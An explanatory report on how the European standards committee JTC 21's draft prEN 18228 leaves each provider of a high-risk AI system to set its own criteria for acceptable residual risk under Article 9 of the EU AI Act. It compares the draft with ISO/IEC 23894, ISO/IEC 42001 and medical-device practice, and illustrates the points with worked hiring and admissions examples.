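# How CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 treats acceptable risk in the European standard for high-risk AI

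## What the AI Act requires and who writes the standard

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses outright and puts light duties on some others, but most of its requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are used in hiring, education, medical devices and similar settings where a bad output can injure people or violate their rights. Among other duties, the provider, meaning the company or body that develops such a system and markets it under its own name, must manage the system's risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no figure for that level and no method for finding one. European standards usually supply this kind of detail, and the committee responsible for writing them for AI is JTC 21, run jointly by two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Under JTC 21's draft standard on risk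 management, prEN 18228, each provider would set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

### Article 9, step by step

The duty sits in Article 9. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online text as of July 2026, a provider has to set up a risk management system, document it and keep it running for the AI system's whole life. (An amending law of the same month, which readers can find in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the date from which the high-risk duties apply.)

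For a tool that ranks job applicants, the provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the tool is used as intended. One such risk is that it ranks women below equally qualified men. Next, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks by considering how likely and how severe the harm is. This step also covers foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a cut-off without opening their applications. Once the tool is on the market, the provider must also evaluate any further risks that monitoring data reveal. Then the provider adopts measures against the risks it has identified.

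Some of the vocabulary comes from EU product law. *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (Evas, 2024), a set of slides by a Commission official, explains that "risk" in the Act means the probability of a harm combined with its severity (international AI guidance uses the word differently). A "hazard", which the Act leaves undefined, is a potential source of harm. The slides also match the measures in Article 9 to the usual sequence in product safety. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". For risks it cannot eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate, such as a human check on every rejection. It also gives information, and sometimes training, to the deployer (the organisation that uses the system).

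Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider must also test the system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Article 9 doesn't set any numerical values for these thresholds.

The measures must be such that the relevant residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". A system could pass the first check and fail the second if a dozen tolerable risks add up to an intolerable one. The article does not say who judges. Since the provider runs the process, it will in practice judge first, and an authority may disagree later. The article also sets no level of acceptable risk, and it does not indicate whether the view that counts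 is the provider's, the employer's, or that of the applicant whom the tool ranked last.

### How the wording came about

The wording of this sentence was disputed. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the two versions side by side, and the final text borrows from both.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted law |
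|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | no mention | involved "when relevant" | no mention |
| Benefits of the system | no mention | weighed against the measures during testing | no mention |
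| What the provider passes on | residual risks | residual risks and "the reasoned judgements made" | information that Article 13 requires |

The final text includes Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but omits its "reasonably", the weighing of benefits and the duty to pass on reasons. The limit to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate comes from the draft by the Council, which represents the member states.

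Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) wrote the closest study of this dispute, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, before the three institutions began negotiating the final text, so they were judging the drafts and hoping to influence the outcome. They called the Commission's "as far as possible" wording unworkable, using evidence from medical devices.

EU law on medical devices also uses the phrase "reduce risks as far as possible", but defines it as reducing them as far as possible without harming the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission's AI proposal took over the phrase and left out the definition. The Commission had read the phrase strictly in the past. In 2010 it objected to ISO 14971, the standard for medical device risk management, because the standard let manufacturers weigh costs. The 2012 European edition then ruled out "economic considerations". The bodies that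 certify devices reported that nobody was sure any more where risk reduction could stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs but put the analysis in a separate document. These are only a few reactions from one industry, but they support the point that when a rule sets no limit on risk reduction, people quietly choose their own.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred reasonableness, which they took from the law of negligence. In negligence cases, a court considers the likelihood and severity of harm, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. For example, no country has a speed limit of 5 km per hour, even though it would save lives. They did not want these factors to count equally, so they suggested a test from British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable", which generally allows a precaution to be omitted only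 if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

They also set out a serious objection to their own position. Weighing a hiring tool's benefits against someone's right to equal treatment is a political judgement. Judges struggle with such questions, engineers have no mandate to settle them, and commercial providers gain by resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. The blunt wording "as far as possible" at least signals that the regulator will not tolerate corner-cutting. They reply that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable under either wording, and that under the Commission's, the "state of the art" and standards would determine the answer. That would "cede control over important matters of public policy to technical standards bodies".

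They had favoured "technically feasible" because the Commission had no record of reading it literally, but thought it workable only alongside Parliament's other references to reasonableness, several of which are missing from the adopted law. The remaining language is softer ("appropriate and targeted" measures, an "appropriate balance" in applying them). The change of wording removed the strictest reading, but legal scholars disagree about whether the new text lets a provider weigh cost or benefit at all.

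Schuett (2022), also working from the draft law, described Article 9 in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* as a backstop for the risk that remains even after a provider has met every other requirement, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy. Fraser and Bello y Villarino added that the criterion for acceptable risk affects those other requirements too, because providers must take their risk management into account when they meet them. A lax criterion would therefore mean less effort on data and oversight as well.

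### What a harmonised standard does

The EU normally leaves such gaps for standards to fill. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that, since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. These standards give a means of meeting the requirements. The laws on machinery, medical devices and toys all work this way.

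The Commission formally asks the standards organisations to write a standard. It then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then the standard has no legal effect under the Act. Afterwards, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which, according to the Commission's FAQ, means public authorities have the burden of proving that the system does not comply. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover, and the presumption applies only to those requirements. A provider may choose to show compliance some other way, but it then has to make the whole case itself.

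If the Commission cites a standard that leaves the level of acceptable risk open, two companies selling similar hiring tools could both follow it fully, one with strict criteria and the other with loose ones, and both would get the presumption of conformity. An authority could still challenge the presumption, but if it found the second company's level of risk too high, it would have to prove a breach of Article 9 without a figure in the law or the standard to point to. It would probably do better to challenge the company's procedure, by showing that the company set its criteria badly or failed to apply them. The choice of risk level, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared would pass to standards bodies, would then have passed on to providers.

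The Commission told the Ombudsman that it would review the AI standards with a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the Commission's criteria, a standard should be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and should avoid interpreting the legal requirements. These criteria conflict when applied to acceptable risk. If the committee set a maximum level, it would arguably be interpreting the word "acceptable", but without one it would leave a choice open and have to keep that choice from being arbitrary. That may be why the scope of prEN 18228, as published on *AI Risk Management*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, calls for "objective criteria" but rules out specifying levels in the same sentence.

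### JTC 21 and its chair

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 on 1 June 2021, about six weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* puts the committee's size at over 300 experts from more than 20 countries. In a July 2025 speech, as reported by CEN-CENELEC, the committee's chair put it at over 1,000 experts from more than 25 countries, which may include people who sit only on the related national committees. Experts join through their national standards bodies, which vote on drafts. Commission officials attend as observers. They comment on drafts and explain the law, but don't vote or write any of the text.

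The committee's five working groups draft the standards. Working Group 2, "Operational aspects", is responsible for those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms in standard-setting. Consumer and trade union organisations also take part in the committee.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission cited a March 2025 committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but conceded that it held no official statistics. A head count is also weak evidence of who does the writing. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November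 2026 without finding maladministration, according to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025). The inquiry concerned the conduct of the Commission, not of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

The committee's chair is Sebastian Hallensleben, a physicist by training who earlier led work on digitalisation and AI at VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. The OECD's *Sebastian Hallensleben* lists him as Chief Trust Officer at Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, and as co-chair of the OECD's expert work on AI risk and accountability. He was still chair in August 2026, when CEN-CENELEC (2026) reported on his speech at a conference in Shanghai. Informa Connect's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, a speaker page for a forum in Brussels that September, lists both posts. He is the committee's most visible member, but his remarks do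 not bind the national bodies.

He and the other members also cannot speak freely about a text in progress. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and their code of conduct bars experts from revealing, without consent, who said what outside the official minutes. The committee's newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), told readers that all ongoing projects were confidential and referred them to their national standards body for details. Until a draft reaches public enquiry, when anyone may read it and comment, members can describe little more than its general direction.

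prEN 18228 reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. This opened the draft to outsiders, but not the minutes or the experts' written contributions, which the Commission says it must withhold to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Outsiders can therefore see that the draft leaves the level of risk to providers, but not who in Working Group 2 argued for or against that.

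## Why the committee did not rely on ISO/IEC 23894

ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, published the AI risk management guidance ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. JTC 21 at first meant to build on it. Under the original work proposal for the European standard, which the British standards body BSI opened for comment, the committee would compare 23894 and a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, with Article 9 and then write text to fill the gaps.

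By September 2024, the committee had declined to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC "due to the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Commission staff and the committee's chair have given fuller reasons, mainly that the international documents and the AI Act define "risk" differently.

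### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 23894 takes its vocabulary from ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad, so the chance that a product will sell twice as well as planned also counts as a risk.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This matches the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is meant for people who write safety standards. Under this definition, a product's benefits are not part of the risk, though they might still matter when someone decides whether the risk is acceptable.

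The hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men can harm many applicants while posing little risk to the vendor's objectives. In an invented example, 10,000 women a year apply through the tool, and the fault pushes 300 of them below the employer's cut-off. The vendor estimates a 2% chance each year that somebody proves this, which would cost it €1 million in claims and lost customers. The fault's expected cost to the vendor is therefore €20,000 a year. If a repair costs €200,000 and delays the next release, a risk manager could classify the fault as minor.

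Under Guide 51, the vendor's finances are irrelevant. Each woman who applies has a 3% chance of being denied fair consideration for a job because of her sex, and this happens to 300 people a year, so the risk is hard to call minor.

The two scores also respond to different events. Liability insurance would bring the first close to zero and leave the second unchanged. A newspaper investigation would raise the first overnight without making the applicants any worse off. Insurance is a standard option in this kind of risk management. *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022) lists it among the possible treatments, along with taking more risk to pursue an opportunity. Peter Deussen, a standards officer at Microsoft, was the editor of 23894.

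The contrast is smaller if the vendor makes fair treatment one of its objectives, which 23894 encourages. It recommends that developers consider effects on human rights and talk to the groups a system may affect, partly because those groups can help define fairness criteria. As Deussen puts it, organisations consider the impact on individuals and society as part of their own risk management. A conscientious vendor could therefore follow 23894 and reach much the same answer as under Guide 51. However, the vendor would still be the one deciding whether the applicant's loss counts, and the AI Act does not allow vendors that choice.

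### The "clear and early" no

The best-known explanation from inside the committee concerns the other international standard. In May 2025 Hallensleben (2025), in *The Role of European Standardization for AI*, a talk for the Norwegian standards body, asked why Europe did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. That standard sets out how an organisation should run a management system for AI, and consultants and testers around the world were already selling services based on it. His slide gives the answer as a "clear and early" no from the EU, and lists three mismatches:

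| ISO/IEC 42001 | What the AI Act needs |
|---|---|
| Risk as uncertainty | Risk as harm and its probability |
| Refers to an organisation | Refers to a product |
| Focuses on good practice | Focuses on measurable, enforceable requirements |

Hallensleben attributes the refusal to the EU, not to his committee. Adam Leon Smith edits prEN 18286, JTC 21's draft standard on quality management. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, he dates the refusal to May 2024, when the Commission's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully fit the Act. He says 42001 faces another obstacle because a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to pick from 42001's list.

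The slide does not mention 23894, but the Commission had already assessed the two standards together. At the May 2024 webinar where Evas explained the Act's concept of risk, Josep Soler Garrido of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, showed another slide that covered both. It listed the same problems for each: a different definition of risk, a focus on organisations with little attention to products, more guidance than requirements, and gaps in technical coverage.

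The text of 23894 supports most of this. The mismatch over the meaning of risk applies in full because 23894 adopts ISO 31000's terms by reference. It also includes a warning that the competing definitions often cause confusion.

CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of 23894, gives guidance for organisations, and its introduction states the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value". It also recommends particular attention to risk at the level of the individual AI project, and an annex relates the risk management process to the stages of an AI system's life cycle, so the point about products needs some qualification. But the project's risk management is still supposed to align with the organisation's objectives.

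23894 fits the Act worse than 42001 does on enforceability, because 42001 contains requirements that an auditor can check a company against and 23894 contains none. Deussen stressed this before 23894 was published ("Guidance only!") and added that it offered no basis for certification. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief that gives its authors' own views, concludes that guidance-only documents "cannot be used for presumption of conformity". So 23894 could not have become the harmonised standard even if its definition of risk had matched the Act's.

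JTC 21 also turned down a joint project, although a new international standard could have contained requirements. The purpose of the document probably mattered more in that decision. The Joint Research Centre brief describes managing AI risks to individuals' health, safety and rights as new in AI standardisation, and says that ISO and IEC's published and ongoing work takes a very different approach to the objectives and definition of risk. In a joint project, the committee would have had to persuade countries outside the EU to write a standard around Article 9, which they had little reason to do.

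### Who sets the criteria

The May 2026 text of prEN 18228 still lets organisations set their own criteria, even though the committee did not rely on ISO/IEC 23894.

| | ISO/IEC 23894 | prEN 18228 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal role | European standard since 2024, with no presumption of conformity | Meant to give a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it |
| Guidance or requirements | Guidance only | Requirements, with some guidance |
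| Whose risk | The organisation's, including effects on others that bear on its objectives | That of people whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system may harm |
| What counts as harm | No separate test: risk is any deviation from objectives, good or bad | Injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights |
| Who sets the criteria | The organisation | The provider |
| What limits the choice | The organisation's objectives and capacity, with advice to consider the law and stakeholders' expectations | Criteria must be objective and relate to harm to people; acceptability depends on society's current values |

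Deussen conjectured in 2022 that approaches to risk management differ in scope and focus but have comparable processes. The conjecture fits these two documents well. In both, the organisation defines criteria, identifies and analyses risks, compares the results with the criteria and acts on the risks that do not meet them. A vendor experienced with 23894 would recognise most of the steps in the draft.

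Under 23894, a company's governing body defines its overall risk appetite, or how much risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its objectives. A vendor with a large appetite for legal risk could leave the fault in its hiring tool and still be following the guidance, at least as far as its own objectives go. The draft, by contrast, again borrows from Guide 51 and defines an acceptable risk as one accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The vendor still chooses the threshold, but it can't justify that choice by saying it can afford the lawsuits.

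This constrains the reasons a provider can give more than it constrains the result. Society's values are not expressed as numbers, so much depends on what makes a criterion "objective".

The committee also narrowed the subject of the standard. The work proposal covered risks with an impact on "individuals, organisations, market and society". The May 2026 draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". A provider can therefore no longer offset harm to applicants against harm to itself in the same assessment.

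### Adopted without becoming the harmonised standard

ISO/IEC 23894 is nevertheless a European standard. CEN approved it on 12 February 2024 without changing the international text, and national standards bodies had until August to give it national status and withdraw any conflicting standards. CEN-CENELEC lists Working Group 2, which is also responsible for prEN 18228, as the drafting committee.

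CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard simply because companies find it useful, while a harmonised standard also needs the Commission's involvement. A vendor may therefore use ISO/IEC 23894 to manage its business risks, but cannot rely on it to show compliance with Article 9.

The adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 was less settled. The committee's status table for August 2024, which ETUC published with its newsletter, lists ISO/IEC 23894 as adopted and notes that the Commission will not harmonise 42001. JTC 21 had approved, against Belgium's vote, a project to adopt 42001 as an ordinary European standard, but had not yet decided whether it still needed to.

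prEN 18228 still draws on international standards. It takes its definitions of hazard, risk and residual risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, and the term "risk management file" from ISO 14971, the medical device standard. In effect, the committee moved from international standards on running an organisation to international standards on making safe products. The draft covers ISO 31000 only in a one-page informative annex, which adds no requirements. The only document the draft makes binding by reference is another JTC 21 draft, on logging, transparency and human oversight.

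### The case for staying closer

European committees use international standards by default. The Vienna Agreement, which governs cooperation between ISO and CEN, allows them to adopt ISO standards in full. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, calls this approach "international first". The European Commission's *General FAQ* also states a preference for international standards, with new European ones where the existing texts do not match the Act. JTC 21 wrote in its 2024 status table that it prefers international standards because using them minimises divergence and speeds up delivery.

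The Joint Research Centre made the fullest case, before the Act was final. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, argued that European standards should bring together and supplement the useful parts of existing international work, to prevent fragmentation in AI risk management and make compliance easier for providers. A company that sells the same hiring tool on several continents would need only one set of procedures, one training course for staff and fewer audits. Many such companies already have the procedures, since ISO 31000 is, according to Deussen, well accepted in industry.

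A few months later, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) found that the international standards then under consideration already covered some of the Act's requirements. That finding did not justify adopting 23894 unchanged. For risk management, the earlier report favoured a standard from IEEE, the engineers' association, because it was more prescriptive and more focused on products than the ISO and IEC documents. Even that standard would have had to be extended beyond the design stage and adapted to the risks in the Act. The European Commission likewise said in a presentation before the Act's adoption that reusing international work must not compromise full alignment with EU values.

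The committee could perhaps have adopted 23894 with European modifications, but it would have had to replace the definition of risk, turn recommendations into requirements and change whose interests the process protects. Little of the original would have remained beyond the order of the steps. The argument for staying close to the original is stronger for 42001, because more of its text can be reused. CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), contains several clauses adapted from 42001 and an annex that maps the two documents to each other. It also warns readers not to confuse risks to the management system with the risks of the AI system itself.

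A global vendor will still duplicate some work. It can use one inventory of faults and one set of test results for both purposes, but it has to evaluate each fault twice. For the hiring tool, the company should record the €20,000 in its own risk register and the 300 applicants in its AI Act file.

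## How the draft makes providers set their own criteria

According to its scope, prEN 18228 requires each provider to draw up "objective criteria for risk acceptability" and does not set levels of acceptable risk itself.

According to DIN's project entry from April 2024, the original scope also included methods for determining whether a package of measures leads to "an acceptable level of risk". The committee seems to have dropped these methods from the scope late. It finalised the draft in December 2025, and in February 2026 ETUC's newsletter reported that a revised scope was awaiting approval, but still used the old description of the standard. The Slovenian abstract of the May 2026 draft still contains the sentence about methods.

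The free preview of the draft ends partway through the definition of acceptable risk, and DIN charges at least €173.40 for the full text in German and English. Anyone without a copy has to judge the later clauses by their titles and by comments from people who know the text.

### From policy to verdict

The draft's contents list puts the criteria for acceptable risk before any analysis of risk. Management first needs a policy for establishing the criteria (clause 4.2.2). Clause 4.4 then has one process for setting and updating the criteria for residual risk and a separate one for the overall residual risk. The order matters because a provider that had already seen its test results could pick criteria that those results meet. Updating the criteria may still allow this to some extent, though Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to define their thresholds before they test.

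Risk analysis (clause 6) comes next and covers much the same steps as Article 9. If the tool was trained on past admissions, one hazard might be that it undervalues foreign school certificates. The harm occurs when the tool wrongly rejects an applicant with such a certificate. The provider estimates how likely and how severe this harm is, then evaluates the result under clause 7, presumably by comparing it with the criterion it set earlier.

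VDE, which also sells consulting on the subject, outlines the steps after that in *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026). Risk control follows the usual product-safety sequence, with design first, then protective measures, then information for users. VDE thinks the standard adds this ranking and that Article 9 has none, whereas Evas, the Commission official, found the same sequence in the article itself.

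The provider then evaluates the remaining risk, checks that its controls are complete and judges the overall residual risk (clause 10). According to VDE, the provider may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable. However, the provider itself decides how much risk is acceptable. It keeps collecting information after launch, so a series of complaints from rejected applicants could lead it to reopen the assessment.

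### The medical-device model

Medical device manufacturers have set their own criteria for acceptable risk for years. The scope of the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 has the same sentence as the draft, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". It requires them to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. ETUC reported that by May 2024 the working group expected to use material from ISO's risk management standards for medical devices.

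The draft seems to omit one part of its model, ISO 14971, which has a separate clause on weighing residual risk against benefit. *Risk Frameworks Beyond ISO 14971*, a guide by the consultancy Hardian Health, explains that manufacturers who follow the standard evaluate residual risk against clinical benefit. The draft's contents list has no separate clause for this, although another clause may still address benefits.

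There is good reason to be wary of weighing benefits against risks here, because the people who bear the risk may not get the benefit. A pacemaker patient risks infection but also gets a steadier heartbeat, so the comparison makes sense. The admissions tool gives the university faster decisions but gives a wrongly rejected student nothing. Without that comparison, though, AI providers can't use the argument that device makers most often use to justify a residual risk, so they need another basis for their criteria.

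### What makes a criterion "objective"

The committee defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", which is the best clue to what it means by "objective". Such data can come from observation, measurement or testing. Annex D, about a page long, discusses this evidence in relation to setting the criteria. The admissions company could, for instance, measure how often experienced staff wrongly reject applicants. That figure would show the error rate universities currently tolerate, but not whether they should tolerate it. The annex is informative, so it adds no requirements.

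A criterion probably doesn't have to be a number. The draft notes that its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure, and an auditor can easily check a non-numerical rule such as "no rejection unless a person has read the application".

According to the draft's introduction, providers should also consider the state of the art when they decide whether a system is fit for the market. This means generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. If most admissions tools wrongly rejected one applicant in a thousand, a company whose tool wrongly rejected ten in a thousand would struggle to defend its criterion. In a young market with no settled practice, the same criterion would be hard to challenge on these grounds.

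Consultation could bring in applicants' views. According to Anita Prinzie of the Belgian company Omina Technologies, who works in the committee's task group on risk management, an earlier draft required consultation with potentially affected people, or civil society organisations on their behalf, in the risk policy, the risk management plan and the risk evaluation. The committee has since renumbered the clauses, and their titles don't mention consultation. The May 2026 text still defines the term, however, and notes that consultation is useful when defining acceptability criteria. It defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision, so the provider still makes the decision.

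The definition of acceptable risk, which refers to society's current values, is the strictest limit on paper but also the hardest to audit. A company could survey the public, but people who have never been through a selection process may care less about wrongful rejections than applicants do, and the definition does not specify whose answers represent society.

### Fundamental rights

Safety engineers know how to classify injuries, but the draft also counts interference with a fundamental right as harm. It defines interference broadly, as impairment of the protection that the right provides, so it can occur even if the person loses nothing and never notices. Reading someone's private data without consent interferes with their privacy even if nothing else follows, and a covert surveillance system can interfere with it even if its targets never discover the system. A provider can still treat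 some interferences as worse than others, but it can't dismiss one as harmless just because nobody complained.

The draft distinguishes absolute rights from qualified ones. Absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, can't be limited even in a state of emergency. It's hard to see what rate of interference with such a right could be acceptable. No provider can prove that the probability is zero, and accepting any higher probability looks like permitting something the law forbids.

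Qualified rights allow interference under certain legal conditions. For these rights, the earlier draft that Prinzie describes referred providers evaluating residual risk to a test of necessity and proportionality "in a democratic society". Courts developed this test mainly for governments, which can point to a public purpose. A software company would have to apply it to its own product and would have a commercial interest in the result. Annex C of the current draft contains about three pages of criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but this annex is informative too.

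The experts had few methods to draw on for defining acceptable risks to fundamental rights. Prinzie asked for suggestions in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, on StandICT.eu, an EU-funded website for people who work on standards. The request explains that many methods exist for defining acceptable residual risks to health and safety, but that there is a "lack of methods" for fundamental rights. In Prinzie's example, an AI system wrongly rejects a student from an education programme, which might infringe the right to education. Prinzie adds that the system's potential benefits typically cannot compensate for such an infringement.

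The only reply to the request recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives and involving the people affected, and it pointed to a paper on AI in network management. It named no established method for setting an acceptable level of risk. One forum thread is weak evidence about a whole field, but Prinzie was helping to write the standard, and a task group that had a good method would have had little reason to ask. The request also repeats the wording of the old scope, so the committee was looking for methods while its standard was still supposed to define them. The committee may have removed that promise from the scope because it had no good method.

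### Two providers and a rejected student

Here is Prinzie's example with invented numbers. Two providers sell admissions tools, and 10,000 people apply through each. Provider A's criterion allows 1% of applicants to be wrongly rejected, and provider B's allows 0.1%. If each tool only just meets its criterion, A's tool wrongly rejects 100 people and B's wrongly rejects 10.

Both criteria are measurable and concern harm to people, and both companies set them in advance. Judging by the clause titles, each company could complete the whole process and declare its residual risk acceptable.

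The demand for evidence mostly burdens B, the stricter company. To measure wrongful rejections, a panel has to re-examine a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's decisions. If it finds no wrongful rejections among 300 applications, A can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%, because a tool with a rate of exactly 1% would pass such a check only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). B needs about 3,000 applications without an error to support its own claim, so it pays for ten times as much testing. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that standards could require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics. That would stop either company from relying on a lucky sample of 50, but it would not make A's criterion stricter.

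An assessor could argue that A falls short of the state of the art, but one better competitor hardly amounts to generally accepted practice. Consulted applicants might well say that 100 wrongful rejections are too many. A would have to consider this but could still keep its figure.

The ranking can even reverse, because the draft includes the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm in the probability of that harm. Suppose universities that use A's tool offer a quick appeal, which corrects 95 of the 100 wrongful rejections, and those that use B's tool offer none. A's tool then leaves five people wrongly excluded and B's leaves ten. A strict reader could object that the first rejection had already interfered with the applicant's right, even if an appeal later corrected it.

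An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed among groups. If 1,000 of A's applicants have a disability and 55 of the 100 wrongful rejections fall on them, their wrongful rejection rate is 5.5%, against 0.5% for everyone else. A would still meet its criterion but might be breaking discrimination law, which binds private companies whatever risk they have declared acceptable. The draft at least gives A a reason to check for such differences, because it defines vulnerable groups to include people with protected characteristics, everyone under 18, and people whose circumstances make their ability to participate in society depend on the system's decisions.

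A's most serious problem may be Article 9's requirement that providers reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. B's tool suggests that 0.1% is feasible. If the requirement also covers risks that already meet the provider's own criterion, A has to improve its tool; otherwise, it can stop at 100 wrongful rejections. The clause titles don't show which reading the draft follows.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* takes a middle position, close to the British "grossly disproportionate" test that Fraser and Bello y Villarino favoured. If matching B would cost A €90,000, or €1,000 for each of the 90 students spared, A would struggle to call the cost grossly disproportionate. This test could distinguish the two companies without a fixed level, but the public part of the draft doesn't require it.

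### The dispute over self-set criteria

Before the Act was in force, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the Act's deliberately open-ended rules left the provider to judge the level of risk. Others expected the standards to narrow that freedom, including Teichmann, who expects standards bodies and regulators to work out metrics and acceptable levels over time. In prEN 18228, however, the standards body leaves the provider to set the acceptable levels.

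Critics object that the provider then judges itself, because under the Act most providers of high-risk systems also carry out their own conformity assessment. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* warns that this risks weakening oversight and the protection of fundamental rights. The admissions company would choose the criterion, test the tool against it and declare the tool compliant without outside review. This is another difference from medical devices, where an independent body has to certify all but the lowest-risk products. A device manufacturer with lax criteria has to explain them to that body, but an AI provider may never have to explain its criteria unless an authority asks.

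In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, propose taking the decision away from both the provider and the committee. They accept that the usual process works for compatibility between products and for minimum levels of health and safety. But they want the European Commission to preside over "common specifications", written through a more open process, where the interests of affected people conflict directly with the provider's. Wrongful rejection fits this description well, because each further reduction costs the provider money and benefits someone else.

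The best reply is that no single level of acceptable risk could fit every use of AI. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate people accept in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose a horizontal standard, which applies across all sectors, to specify the process and the kinds of evidence, and sector profiles to add the thresholds. A profile for a clinical triage tool, for example, could set a minimum share of sick patients that the tool must identify. The draft leaves room for this, because its introduction says that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for a particular AI system.

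This is a convincing argument against setting one number for all of AI, but a much weaker one for letting A and B pick different numbers for the same kind of tool. Bisconti and Galisai don't argue for that, and they name education among the sectors that should have profiles. Until someone writes a profile for admissions, each provider in effect writes its own. Even sector profiles would not fully satisfy Yeung and Shaw if the same standards bodies wrote them, because choosing the number would still be a political decision.

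### The chair on "good enough"

Hallensleben, the committee's chair, does not appear to have said in public how much risk is acceptable or who should decide. The closest statement is a January 2026 slide in *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond* (Hallensleben, 2026), which describes the Act's high-risk rules as "Broad requirements only" with "Details to be defined elsewhere". For acceptable risk, those details have been left to the provider's own policy.

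Hallensleben has shown more interest in the related question of how to decide when an AI system is "good enough" to go live. His autumn slides, *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (Hallensleben, 2025), presented a set of open-source quality metrics that Resaro and others had initiated as a first step towards standards. The metrics are meant to help business, governance and technical teams make that decision and judge which of several systems is better in a given scenario. The slides give no acceptance levels.

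Resaro, the testing company that employs Hallensleben, could gain customers if providers have to find and defend their own thresholds. That is a reason to read the slide with some care, but it isn't evidence that Resaro's interest influenced the draft.

The metrics might help a provider produce evidence for its criteria, but a tool can be good enough to go live and still pose an unacceptable risk. A university might buy provider A's tool because it handles 99% of applicants without a wrongful rejection and saves months of staff time. Article 9 is supposed to protect the 100 people in the other 1%, who have no say in the purchase.

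## Why the standard is late

The catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition of prEN 18228 gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for sending the draft to public enquiry, where national bodies vote on it. CEN and CENELEC sent it on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months late. The other standards for the AI Act are also late. Adam Leon Smith, who edits the quality management standard, wrote in 2025 that the whole set was due by that August.

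| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for AI standards |
| April 2024 | DIN opens its project for the risk management standard |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | prEN 18228 misses its date for public enquiry; the Commission reviews all the drafts |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the date for the full set |
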